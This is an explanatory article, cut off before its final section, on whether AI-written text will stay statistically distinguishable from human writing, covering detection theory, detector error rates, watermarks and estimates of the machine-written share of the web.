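# Will AI output stay statistically distinguishable from human work?

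## What it means to tell machine text from human text

AI text detection means judging whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes by predicting one token after another. The model that wrote a text is its generator, and any procedure for judging where a text came from is a detector. The terms "generator" and "detector" also apply to images, sound and video.

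*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) treated detection as a statistical test between authentic and generated text before most people had heard of language models. Demand for detection became widespread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied applications to an American master's program that forbids AI help. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a commercial detector classed as mainly AI-written. Some institutions now act on detector results. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that in 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran every submission to one of its tracks through a detector and rejected 178 of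 them, or 18.4% of the track, without review.

### Two lotteries

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) models human and machine writing as two probability distributions over all possible essays. An essay x has probability h(x) under the human distribution and m(x) under the machine distribution. Given an essay, a detector has to identify which distribution it was drawn from.

The best score for telling machine text from human text is the likelihood ratio, m(x)/h(x). An essay that is fifty times as likely under the machine distribution as under the human one has a ratio of 50. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test detects more machine text while wrongly flagging the same share of human text. Statisticians usually take the logarithm, so that positive scores favor machine authorship and negative scores favor human authorship.

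Even this ideal test makes mistakes when a text, such as a two-line thank-you note, could come from either lottery. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between m(x) and h(x) over all texts, measures how far apart the lotteries are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no text can come from both. When human and machine texts are equally common, the lowest average error that any detector can reach, however good its algorithm, is half of one minus this distance. At a distance of 0.9, that is 5%.

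Nobody can compute the ratio for real essays, because nobody knows h or m. Schnell also doubts that there is a single h. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth revision and a scientist writing in a second language are unlikely to share one distribution. The value of m also varies with the model's version, its instructions and its sampling settings, which control how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one. A working detector therefore approximates a ratio between two varying quantities, and only testing can show how good the approximation is.

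### Thresholds and errors

Most detectors give each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as machine-made. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that score above the threshold. The detection rate is the share of machine texts that score above it, and the miss rate is the share of machine texts that don't. Raising the threshold can lower the false-positive and detection rates but never increase them, so reducing false positives generally means missing more machine texts.

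Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured this trade-off on 1,992 human passages and machine counterparts of each. Raising the threshold of the commercial detector Pangram from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered its false-positive rate from 0.1% to zero and raised its miss rate on text from GPT-4.1 from 0.45% to 1.6%. They suggest that an institution first set the highest false-positive rate it will tolerate, which they call a policy cap, and then compare detectors by how much machine text each catches under that cap.

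Research papers often report a different number, the AUROC. It is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can mislead anyone who has to act on a detector's verdict. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) points out that the AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including rates far too high for real use.

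A modest drop in AUROC can hide a large drop in detection at a low false-positive rate. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) ran Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that scores predictability, on text that small open models had written from scratch and on human text that the same models had rewritten. AUROC was 0.990 on the first and 0.874 on the second, while the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 91.2% to 30.8%. Most of the rewritten texts still scored above a typical human text, which is enough for a decent AUROC. But to be flagged at a 1% false-positive rate, a text must score above nearly all human texts, and most of the rewritten texts did not.

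Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that a detector used in plagiarism cases should have a false-positive rate below 1% and a detection rate above 90%. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how common machine writing is.

### What a flag is worth

If a machine wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays, a detector that catches 90% of machine text flags 900 of them. At a 1% false-positive rate, it also flags 90 of the 9,000 human essays, so about one in eleven of its 990 flags is wrong. With the same detection rate but a 0.01% false-positive rate, it flags about one human essay, so only one flag in roughly 900 is wrong.

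The share of machine essays in the pile, known as the base rate, matters just as much:

| Machine-written essays among 10,000 | Caught at a 90% detection rate | Wrong flags at a 1% false-positive rate | Wrong flags at a 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 99 of 189 (52%) | about 1 of 91 (1%) |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 of 990 (9%) | about 1 of 901 (0.1%) |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 of 4,550 (1%) | fewer than 1 of 4,501 (0.01%) |

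A flag multiplies the odds that a machine wrote an essay by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. If machines wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays, the odds start at 1 to 9. A detector that catches 90% of machine essays and has a 1% false-positive rate multiplies those odds by 90, giving 10 to 1. With a 0.01% false-positive rate, it multiplies the starting odds by 9,000, giving 1,000 to 1.

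The middle row is realistic for coursework. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, reports that 12% of UK undergraduates pasted AI text straight into their submissions in 2026, up from 3% in 2024. These figures are based on survey answers and are shares of students rather than of essays. The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied probably fall between the middle and bottom rows, since the average AI user in the two earlier cycles submitted two or three machine-written essays out of five.

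All this makes a reading such as "98% AI-generated" hard to interpret. It could be the probability that a machine wrote the essay, as an instructor will naturally assume, but Schnell lists other possibilities, including a rescaled model score and the fraction of sentences that look machine-like. Even if it is a probability, it holds only for the base rate that the detector's makers assumed when they calibrated it.

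A false-positive rate of 0.01% is also hard to establish, because it takes thousands of human texts to expect even one error. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged none of 200 human texts. A detector with a true rate of 1.5% would still flag none of them about one time in twenty. In a larger test, Nakajima and Mizuno ran Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and got one false flag, which puts the true rate for such abstracts somewhere between 0.0005% and 0.11%. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports no false flags from a newer Pangram version on 9,687 human documents in English. The best detectors therefore seem to belong in the table's right-hand column, at least for the kinds of human writing in these collections.

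### How detectors work

A statistical detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model, without any training on labelled examples. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the words in the text. Machine text tends to have low perplexity. DetectGPT refines this approach by checking whether small changes to the wording make the text less probable, as they tend to do when a model wrote it. These methods can mistake human work for machine text because people also write predictable prose, especially in technical fields or in a second language.

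Trained detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled human and machine texts, much as a spam filter learns from labelled email. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how one such detector was trained. For each human text in the training set, a language model writes a counterpart with closely matching content, so that the classifier can't rely on topic to tell them apart. The developers then run a first version of the classifier on a large pool of other human texts, collect the ones it wrongly flags, generate machine counterparts for those as well, and train again on the enlarged set. Classifiers of this kind can be nearly perfect on text like their training data. When Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five of them in *Detecting the Machine*, each reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on such text, but all of them did worse on a different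 collection.

A prompted detector is a general language model asked to judge who wrote a text. Until recently this worked badly. Baidya and colleagues, using older models, found that it did much worse than trained classifiers. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models from the past two years the same prompt. GPT-4o, from 2024, judged who wrote the prose correctly 55% of the time, close to chance, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts at a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, level with Pangram 4.1. A Pangram employee co-wrote the study, though the company had little to gain from that result.

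All of these methods look for unintended traces that the generator left in the text. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the generator deliberately adds as it writes, and someone with the right key can test for it. In lottery terms, the watermark moves m away from h. Provenance metadata, as in the C2PA standard, leaves the text unchanged and attaches a signed record of how the file was made. *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good...* (Tewari, 2025) describes the watermark check as verification, which depends on the AI company's cooperation. A missing mark proves little, since many generators add none. Schnell notes that a valid signature does not guarantee that the record is true or complete.

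### Why the forecast has no single answer

Published detection rates from 2026 range from less than 4% to 100%, mostly because the researchers were testing different things.

How often detectors catch machine text depends heavily on which model wrote it and what instructions the model was given. For *Synthetic Sources?*, three recent models wrote text from only the first four words of a human passage, and Pangram and GPTZero caught all 200 results. Nakajima and Mizuno instead had 23 models reduce scientific abstracts to their key points and then write new abstracts from those points. Pangram classified 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that detectors mostly target what models write in response to common, direct prompts, which is only part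 of what models can write. They also cite evidence that small changes to sampling settings can severely reduce a detector's accuracy.

Detection is also less reliable on short texts. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, Pangram wrongly flagged essentially no long human-written passages as AI-generated, but it wrongly flagged 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews under 50 words. GPTZero's AUROC on such short texts fell as low as 0.78.

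Whether a person or a model wrote the original text also affects detection. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 30.8% of the human texts that a model had rewritten, but Perrone and Romano found that it flagged 78.3% when a model had rewritten its own output. This may be partly because the models changed the human texts more.

Detection also depends on what the detector was trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers of the same design on different models' rewrites. One trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught 97.4% of them, while one trained only on rewrites by Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

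These differences stem from a disagreement about what counts as machine text. Desai and colleagues separate a document's prose from its ideas. Either can come from a person or a model, which gives four combinations that a yes-or-no label cannot distinguish. In their benchmarks, they label any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even if the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) recorded 99 people writing more than 350 texts, most with a model's help, and logged the origin of every token. Under one common rule, a document is AI-written once the machine's share of tokens passes some threshold. Changing that threshold can change the same text's label from human to AI, but papers often don't state what threshold they use.

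In late 2026, detecting that a well-known model wrote a student's 800-word essay from a plain prompt is close to a solved problem. The problem is far from solved for a paragraph that a person drafted and a brand-new model polished, and people may not even agree on how to label such a paragraph. Geng and Poibeau suspect that researchers who disagree about detectability often differ less over technical matters than over how much human involvement they have in mind.

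### Four answers

People give four main answers to the question of whether detection will last.

Some argue that detection must fail because language models learn to imitate human writing. On this view, as models improve, the distribution of machine text, m, moves toward that of human text, h, and even the best possible detector gets worse. Sadasivan and colleagues formalized this argument and added that someone trying to evade detection can use a strong model to bring the two distributions even closer.

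Others reply that machine text can always be told from human text, given enough of it. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty and colleagues argue that unless the two distributions are identical, each additional sample adds evidence, and the total variation distance between collections of human and machine text approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow.

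A more empirical camp says that detectors keep pace with new models, whatever their theoretical limits. Its evidence is that Jabarian and Imas in 2025, and Desai and colleagues in 2026, measured very low error rates against the strong models of each year. But Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race, and they call for regular public audits because they do not expect their results to stay constant.

The remaining answer is that only deliberate marks will keep machine text distinguishable from human text in the long run. It starts from the view, which Tewari shares, that detectors are unlikely to gain a lasting advantage over generators and people trying to evade detection. If accidental traces are unreliable, the evidence has to be added when the text is made, as a watermark or a signed record. That works only if the companies behind the generators agree to add the marks, and if the marks survive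 users' attempts to remove them.

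## Whether theory shows that detection must fail

The prediction that detection must fail rests on a theorem and a forecast. The theorem, which Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2023, limits how accurate any detector can be once machine text and human text have similar enough distributions. The forecast is that generators will produce text that similar to human writing. The theorem is easy to check, so most of the disagreement is over the forecast and how much text a detector gets to see.

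### The limit on any detector

Any detector with a threshold flags the set of texts that score above it. The detection rate is the probability that a machine text falls into this set, and the false-positive rate is the probability that a human text does. Total variation distance (TV) can be defined as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. The detection rate minus the false-positive rate is the gap for the flagged set, so it cannot exceed the TV between machine and human text.

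To get from a single threshold to the AUROC, Sadasivan and colleagues plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC is the area under that curve. The highest curve that TV allows starts at a detection rate equal to TV, climbs in step with the false-positive rate and flattens out at 1. The area under it gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate | Lowest average error if half the texts are machine-made |
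|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

Here too, a detector can have a respectable AUROC but a low detection rate, as the middle row shows. For plagiarism cases, Sadasivan and colleagues suggested a standard of a detection rate above 90% with a false-positive rate below 1%. A detector can meet that standard only if TV is above 0.89.

They also show that nobody can improve on the bound using TV alone, because for any human distribution they can construct a machine distribution and a detector that reaches the bound exactly. The same reasoning works when the human distribution is one person's writing or the machine distribution is a paraphrasing tool's output. The paraphrasing case extends the theorem to watermarks. A watermark raises TV, but if a paraphraser's output is close to what people would write, either the watermark is gone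 or the test for it also flags many people's writing.

Some writers go further and call detection mathematically impossible. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) makes this claim about perfect detection. The claim is true, because people can in principle type anything a model can generate, so TV is always below 1 and some error is unavoidable. But it is weak, because at a TV of 0.999 the best detector would be wrong only once in 2,000 texts.

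### Pseudorandom generators

Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who designed a well-known watermark, objected on technical grounds that the real TV is close to 1. This would make the bound useless, because at a TV of 1 it allows perfect detection. Their argument relies on the fact that language models pick words using pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. With a 64-bit seed, a model can produce at most about 18 quintillion different texts from one prompt. That is a tiny fraction of the plausible 500-token texts, so a person would almost never write one of them.

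Sadasivan and colleagues accept that TV is close to 1 in this sense but reply that no practical detector could use this. Without the seed, a detector would have to work out whether any seed could have produced the text, and no efficient algorithm can do that for a good pseudorandom generator. They define a computational version of TV that counts only the differences an algorithm can find in polynomial time (roughly, in a time that stays manageable as texts get longer). This version exceeds the TV of a truly random generator by at most a tiny amount, ε. The AUROC bound therefore still holds for any practical detector, with ε added to the right-hand side.

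The reply assumes that the detector doesn't know the seed and can't guess it. Someone who knows the seed can predict the model's choices, and some watermarks rely on this. A user who wants to avoid detection can randomize the seed if the software allows it.

### The argument from training

The bound holds whatever TV is, so it gives no reason to expect a small TV. The usual reason comes from how language models learn. For each token of human text, the training procedure penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss, and it has two parts:

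- the entropy of human text, which is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model;
- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from human text to the model, which is the average of log(h/m) over human text.

No model can change the entropy of human text. Any improvement in the loss on fresh human text is therefore a reduction in KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality then limits TV:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

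Here KL is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Silva argues in an essay that training reduces KL, that KL limits TV, and that TV limits detection. In a formal paper, Silva proves that the best detector's advantage shrinks to zero as the loss approaches the entropy of human text, and extends the result to texts written in a given context. *Uncertainty in Authorship* describes convergence as the goal of training. It cites work by Chang and McCallum on structural limits that keep current models from fully matching human text, but predicts that better architectures will keep narrowing the gap.

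The chain is valid, but it gives a useful limit only if the model is extremely good, because divergences add up over tokens. If a model is off by 0.001 nats per token, each token is about 0.1% more probable under the human distribution than under the model, on a geometric average. Over 500 tokens the divergence is 0.5 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits TV to √0.25, or 0.5. At 0.01 nats per token the total is 5 nats and the limit is 1.58, which rules nothing out because TV can never exceed 1.

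| Divergence per token | Limit on TV, 100 tokens | Limit on TV, 500 tokens | Limit on TV, 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 nats | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 nats | 0.22 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.01 nats | 0.71 | none | none |

To guarantee a total variation distance of 0.1 or less on a 500-token text, the divergence would have to be no more than 0.00004 nats per token. Nobody can calculate the actual divergence from a model's training loss, because the entropy of human text is unknown.

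A cell with no limit doesn't mean detection works, either. Pinsker's inequality gives only an upper limit, and TV can be small even when KL is large. For example, this happens when a model closely matches human writing but almost never produces some rare kind of text that people occasionally write.

The argument also covers only base models, which are trained just to predict the next token. The chatbots people use also go through post-training, which rewards useful answers instead of likely ones, so a lower loss in pretraining doesn't guarantee human-like writing after post-training.

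KL divergence also matters to the other side of the debate. In 2020, *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* related it to the error exponent, the rate at which the best detector's errors fall as a text gets longer. In the standard theory, if the false-positive rate stays fixed, the lowest possible miss rate eventually shrinks by a factor of e for each additional nat of divergence. At 0.001 nats per token, it would halve about every 700 tokens, so a difference too small to detect on one page may be detectable in a book.

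### How much text is enough

Chakraborty and colleagues base their reply on this effect. They accept the AUROC bound but apply it to a collection of n independent texts, all written by people or all by a machine, instead of a single text.

The proof that such collections separate as n grows relies on counting texts. By the definition of TV, machine texts fall into some set more often than human texts do, and the difference in probability equals TV. Suppose 55% of machine texts and 45% of human texts open by restating the question, and the two don't differ otherwise. TV is then 0.1, and a single text is very little evidence of its source. But among n texts the expected counts differ by 0.1 × n, while the random scatter in each count grows only with the square root of n. With enough texts, a detector can set a threshold between the two expected counts and rarely be wrong.

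The theorem states that the number of texts needed to reach a given AUROC is on the order of

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.1, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.595 on one text. In the proof by Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of texts for reaching 0.95 is ln(2/0.05)/0.1², or about 369.

That number is somewhat optimistic. The proof assumes that the best detector reaches the AUROC bound, but for many pairs of distributions it falls short. Without that assumption, the same counting argument guarantees an AUROC of 0.95 with about 600 texts, and a detection rate of 90% at a 1% false-positive rate with about 670.

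These are worst-case figures. In the example of texts that restate the question, about 135 texts would be enough for an AUROC of 0.95. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives a limit on how fast AUROC can rise with more text. For n independent texts, a limit of this kind is 1 − (1 − TV)²ⁿ/2, so at a TV of 0.1 no detector can reach 0.95 with fewer than 11 texts. Eleven would be enough only if 10% of machine texts were of a kind that people never write, 10% of human texts were of a kind that machines never write, and the rest were indistinguishable.

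In the worst case, the number of texts needed grows quickly as the distributions converge. If TV falls from 0.1 to 0.01, it rises from 600 to 60,000. Silva is pessimistic about detection but derives a similar relationship, proving that the best detector's advantage grows at most with the square root of the number of texts. Silva concludes that detection still fails as the distributions converge. That is right if models improve without limit while the supply of text stays fixed, as it does for a student's essay, but it's less clearly right for an account that keeps posting.

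Chakraborty and colleagues also ran experiments, which are weaker evidence than the theorem. They had GPT-2, a model from 2019, continue the openings of news and Wikipedia articles, and estimated the best possible AUROC from the frequencies of word sequences. The estimate rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six. Part of that rise may be an artifact, because with 500 passages of each kind, most six-word sequences probably occur only once, so even two samples of human text would look very different.

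A simple classifier improved from 0.73 on single passages to 0.97 on pairs. If its scores were roughly normally distributed, a second independent passage would have raised 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something besides the extra text must have helped, perhaps the retraining on pairs. The more convincing result is that existing detectors from OpenAI and ZeroGPT improved from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the passages got longer.

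### When texts count as separate evidence

In a later version of their paper, Sadasivan and colleagues objected that real texts are rarely independent. Sentences in a document depend on one another, a teacher can't ask for several essays per assignment, and a person may have helped write some of a bot's posts. This objection matters more for some collections of text than for others.

The sentences of a long document share a topic, a writer and often a single prompt. A writer who likes to restate the question will do it throughout, so the tenth instance adds much less evidence than the first. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, in which a number ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly each sentence follows the average of the earlier sentences on the same topic. Detection requires more text as ρ grows.

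This second guarantee covers only weak dependence. If each topic takes up five sentences and TV is 0.1 per sentence, the formula gives no finite answer once ρ exceeds about 0.06, because the required amount of text grows faster than the text itself. Sentences in ordinary prose may well depend on each other more than that. Schnell makes the safer claim that a longer text can't make the best possible detector worse, but that the detector's error need not fall to zero.

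Posts from one account come closer to independent samples, since they are usually about different things on different days. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a suspected Twitter bot, from which a few hundred posts are easy to collect. The theorem still assumes that every post has the same kind of author, which is false if a person writes half of them and a model writes the rest.

A less obvious problem is which human writing to compare with. Both theorems use the kind of single human distribution that Schnell doubts, and *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey that compares the two results, includes the same objection. An account belongs to one person, so its posts differ from a sample of posts by many people. If the owner writes much like the model, at a TV of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the worst-case requirement rises from 600 posts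 to 15,000, and more posts by other people don't help to meet it.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies this to a university that gets one essay from each student and doesn't know how that student normally writes. Suppose that 10% of students write within a TV of 0.05 of machine text. A detector that catches 80% of machine essays must flag at least 75% of these students' honest essays, because the two rates can't differ by more than 5 percentage points. Even if it never flags an honest essay by any other student, its average false-positive rate across all students is at least 7.5%.

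Garland also considers a university that requires a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every student. If the student whose writing is closest to the machine's is at a total variation (TV) distance of 0.05 from it, no detector can catch more than 6% of machine essays. This limit would hold even if AI models stopped improving.

Garland stresses that these percentages are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the inequality can also be applied in reverse, starting from measured detection rates. Desai and colleagues' best results, 97% detection with about 0.01% false positives, are possible only if fewer than about one in 9,000 of the human texts came from writers within 0.05 of the machine. Either such writers are very rare or the test collections contained few of them. Garland advises universities, among other things, to build a profile of each student's writing from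 several submissions, which replaces an unknown human distribution with a partly known one.

### Estimating the machine-written share of a corpus

A corpus such as the web offers far more text than any single author, and from many independent writers. It mixes human and machine work, so the useful quantity is the share that machines wrote. A detector too unreliable to judge one page can still estimate that share.

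Consider a detector that catches 60% of machine pages and wrongly flags 10% of human pages. If one page in ten is machine-written, 60% of its flags are wrong, and nobody should act on any one of them. Now suppose that it flags 2,250 pages in a different sample of 10,000. If a share p of that sample is machine-written, the detector should flag a share of 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.225 gives p = 25%. The general formula is:

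machine share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With 10,000 independent pages, the sampling error is about ±1.6 percentage points, and with a million it is about ±0.16. A larger sample doesn't correct wrong assumptions about the error rates, though. If the false-positive rate is really 12%, the machine share is 22%, not 25%. The denominator can't exceed TV, so as machine text approaches human text, the number of pages needed for a given precision grows with 1/TV², as in the theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues. Someone studying the web can usually collect that many.

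*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 web domains. The pages come from 71 snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026, in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Pages on one site tend to resemble each other, so the researchers sampled domains first and then pages within them.

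They ran an open version of the Pangram classifier on every page and a statistical detector, Binoculars, on the English pages only. On a multilingual benchmark, Binoculars had caught just 15% of the non-English machine text. They decided against adding the commercial Pangram 4 because its errors were too similar to the open version's for it to provide much more evidence.

Their statistical model uses a false-positive rate and a detection rate for each detector. The false-positive rates come mostly from pages from before 2022, when almost no machine text was online and nearly every flag must therefore be an error. The detection rates come from four collections of texts with known origins. In the model, false-positive rates can vary by language, text length, type of domain and how central the site is in the web's network of links, and detection rates can vary by language. They then reweight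 the results to match the makeup of all eligible pages in the archive.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites and 27.5% on the least central. Before commercial chatbots, the raw share of flagged pages was well above the corrected estimate, partly because of false positives and partly because the raw share reflects the makeup of the sample.

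The real uncertainty is probably larger than the narrow interval suggests, because the false-positive rates are based mainly on how people wrote before 2022. If people have since picked up phrasing from chatbots, detectors may flag more human pages, which would make the estimate too high. It would be too low if the newest models are harder to detect than those in the benchmarks. The model allows error rates to shift after 2022, but the older pages can't be used to measure how far they have shifted. Still, an error of a few points wouldn't change the main finding, which doesn't depend on classifying any single page reliably.

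### What is proved and what is assumed

The AUROC bound, the link from KL divergence to TV and the separation of large independent collections are mathematical results that neither side disputes. Schnell points out that they are compatible, because one concerns distributions that move closer together and another concerns evidence that accumulates while some difference remains. Each side has to add an assumption to predict what will happen to real detectors.

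The argument that detection must fail assumes that the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues first stated this as fact and later added two experiments. In one, they trained small networks on artificial data whose true distribution they knew, and TV fell as the networks got larger. In the other, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text. Estimating TV over whole texts is infeasible, so they divided the vocabulary into five groups, replaced every token with its group and compared the resulting sequences. The distance between these sequences fell with model size at every sequence length they tried.

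The GPT-2 experiment is weak support. Merging tokens into groups can't increase TV, so the measured distance is a lower limit on the real one and can fall even if the real one doesn't. The models are also base models from 2019, whereas people who use detectors today mostly want to catch text written by assistants.

Detectors provide better evidence about TV, but they can only show that it is large. Garland notes that if a detector has accuracy a on an equal mix of human and machine texts, then TV is at least 2a − 1. A poor detector doesn't show that TV is small, because a better one might exist. The best rates in the tests by Desai and colleagues imply that TV is at least about 0.97 for the texts in that benchmark. The convergence that the theorem requires had clearly not happened by 2026 for fully machine-written prose of that kind.

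The TV is less certain for human text that a model has rewritten. Perrone and Romano's AUROC of 0.874 implies that it is at least 0.5, but it could be much higher, and nobody knows how much.

**The optimists assume that someone can build the best possible detector.** Their theorem is about a detector that is given the probability of every text under both distributions. The proof shows that some set of texts can be used to tell the distributions apart, but gives no way to find it. Developers have to learn the difference from examples, and they may not have enough from the right model or the right kind of writer. When the difference is small, learning it could take far more text than the theorem requires for detection once the difference is known.

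Pseudorandom output shows how far practical detectors can fall short of the best possible one. Its total variation distance (TV) from truly random output is almost 1, yet no practical detector can tell the two apart. This gap doesn't weaken the pessimists' argument, because a limit on the best possible detector also applies to every other detector.

Sadasivan and colleagues have kept their theorem through later versions of their paper, but they now call it a "hardness result" instead of an impossibility result. They conclude from their experiments that reliable detection will become increasingly difficult. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues still hold in *Position* (2024), the published version of their reply, that detection is feasible, and they give guidelines on how much text it takes. They argued in 2023 that people write in such varied ways that models are unlikely to match human writing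 exactly. That may be true, but a model doesn't need an exact match to defeat detection on a single essay.

Silva and *Uncertainty in Authorship* are the most pessimistic about detection. Silva describes the convergence of AI and human text as an assumption with empirical support, and makes an exception for generators that cooperate, for instance by adding watermarks. *Uncertainty in Authorship* treats detection as possible only until models approximate human text well enough. Geng and Poibeau expect the gap to keep narrowing, partly because people who read a lot of machine text may start to write like it, but never to close completely. They still doubt that accurate detection is possible in many practical cases.

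## The case that detectors keep pace with language models

We can't infer much about working detectors from a limit on the best possible one, because they may start far below that limit and improve even while it falls. People who think that detectors keep pace with language models therefore cite how detectors have performed in practice. Language models have improved enormously since 2019, yet the best detectors of 2026 make fewer errors than the first ones made on GPT-2.

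### From GPT-2 to the withdrawn classifier

In November 2019 OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, which it had held back for fear of misuse, along with a detector for its output. OpenAI built the detector by retraining RoBERTa, an open language model from Facebook, to tell GPT-2 text from human web text. It reported an accuracy of about 95%, which it considered too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone, and warned that text from larger models was harder to classify.

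GPT-3, which followed in 2020, was more than a hundred times as large. When OpenAI asked readers whether short news articles came from the model, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers suggested that automatic detectors might do better. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, from the same year, argued on theoretical grounds that detection gets harder as models predict human text more closely, because there are fewer differences for a detector to find.

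Detectors performed poorly in 2023, and for a while it seemed that they would not keep pace with language models. On 31 January, two months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI released a new classifier for text from many models. On OpenAI's own test set, it caught 26% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If a machine wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays, such a detector would catch 260 and wrongly flag 810, so about three flags in four would be wrong. OpenAI said at the launch that it was unclear whether detection would have a long-term advantage, and in July it withdrew the classifier because of its low accuracy. Other tools of that year were not much better. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023) covers 14 of them, none of which reached 80% accuracy.

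In the autumn of 2024, Axios' *Teachers still can't trust AI text checkers* (2024) reported that none of the early detectors had been very effective and that the problem had since become worse. That same autumn, Tech Brew's *Most AI text detectors aren't as reliable as advertised, study finds* (2024) reported that an unusual symbol in the text could defeat many detectors, and that some worked on student essays but not on news articles.

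These outdated results explain why so many people believe that detectors don't work, but they are poor evidence about the detectors on sale in late 2026.

### How trained detectors cut their errors

By early 2024 one company was reporting much better results. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* gives an accuracy of 99% on the company's own benchmark, on which GPTZero missed 10% of machine texts and Originality, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the choice of training examples. Pangram's developers pair each human text with a machine-written counterpart, which they call a "synthetic mirror". This keeps the classifier from separating the two groups by topic, as it could if the human texts were restaurant reviews and the machine texts were chatbot answers. They also retrain the classifier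 on human texts that it wrongly flagged.

The retraining step is needed because errors become rare. A classifier that is right 99% of the time learns very little from more random texts, since it already classifies nearly all of them correctly. Pangram says its initial dataset did not contain enough signal to get from 99% to 99.999%. The developers therefore repeat the search for wrongly flagged texts several times, and each round needs a bigger pool of human writing than the last. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a pool of 100,000 human texts yields 1,000 errors to learn from. At 0.0041%, the rate the company now reports, finding 1,000 errors takes about 24 million texts.

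For version 3, the developers added partly edited text. They had three language models apply 303 editing instructions to human writing, and labeled each result with the amount of editing it contained. The classifier can therefore report a degree of AI involvement. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a score of up to 0.25 means human, 0.75 or more means AI, and the scores in between are divided into two grades of AI assistance.

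This training method reduces false positives more effectively than misses. Human writing from before 2022 is plentiful, its origin is fairly certain and it doesn't change, so developers can keep searching it for texts their detector wrongly flags. Machine writing changes with every new model, so the machine-written counterparts go out of date. That may be why Pangram almost never flags a human text, even in tests where it misses a lot of machine writing, such as Nakajima and Mizuno's test on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

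### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

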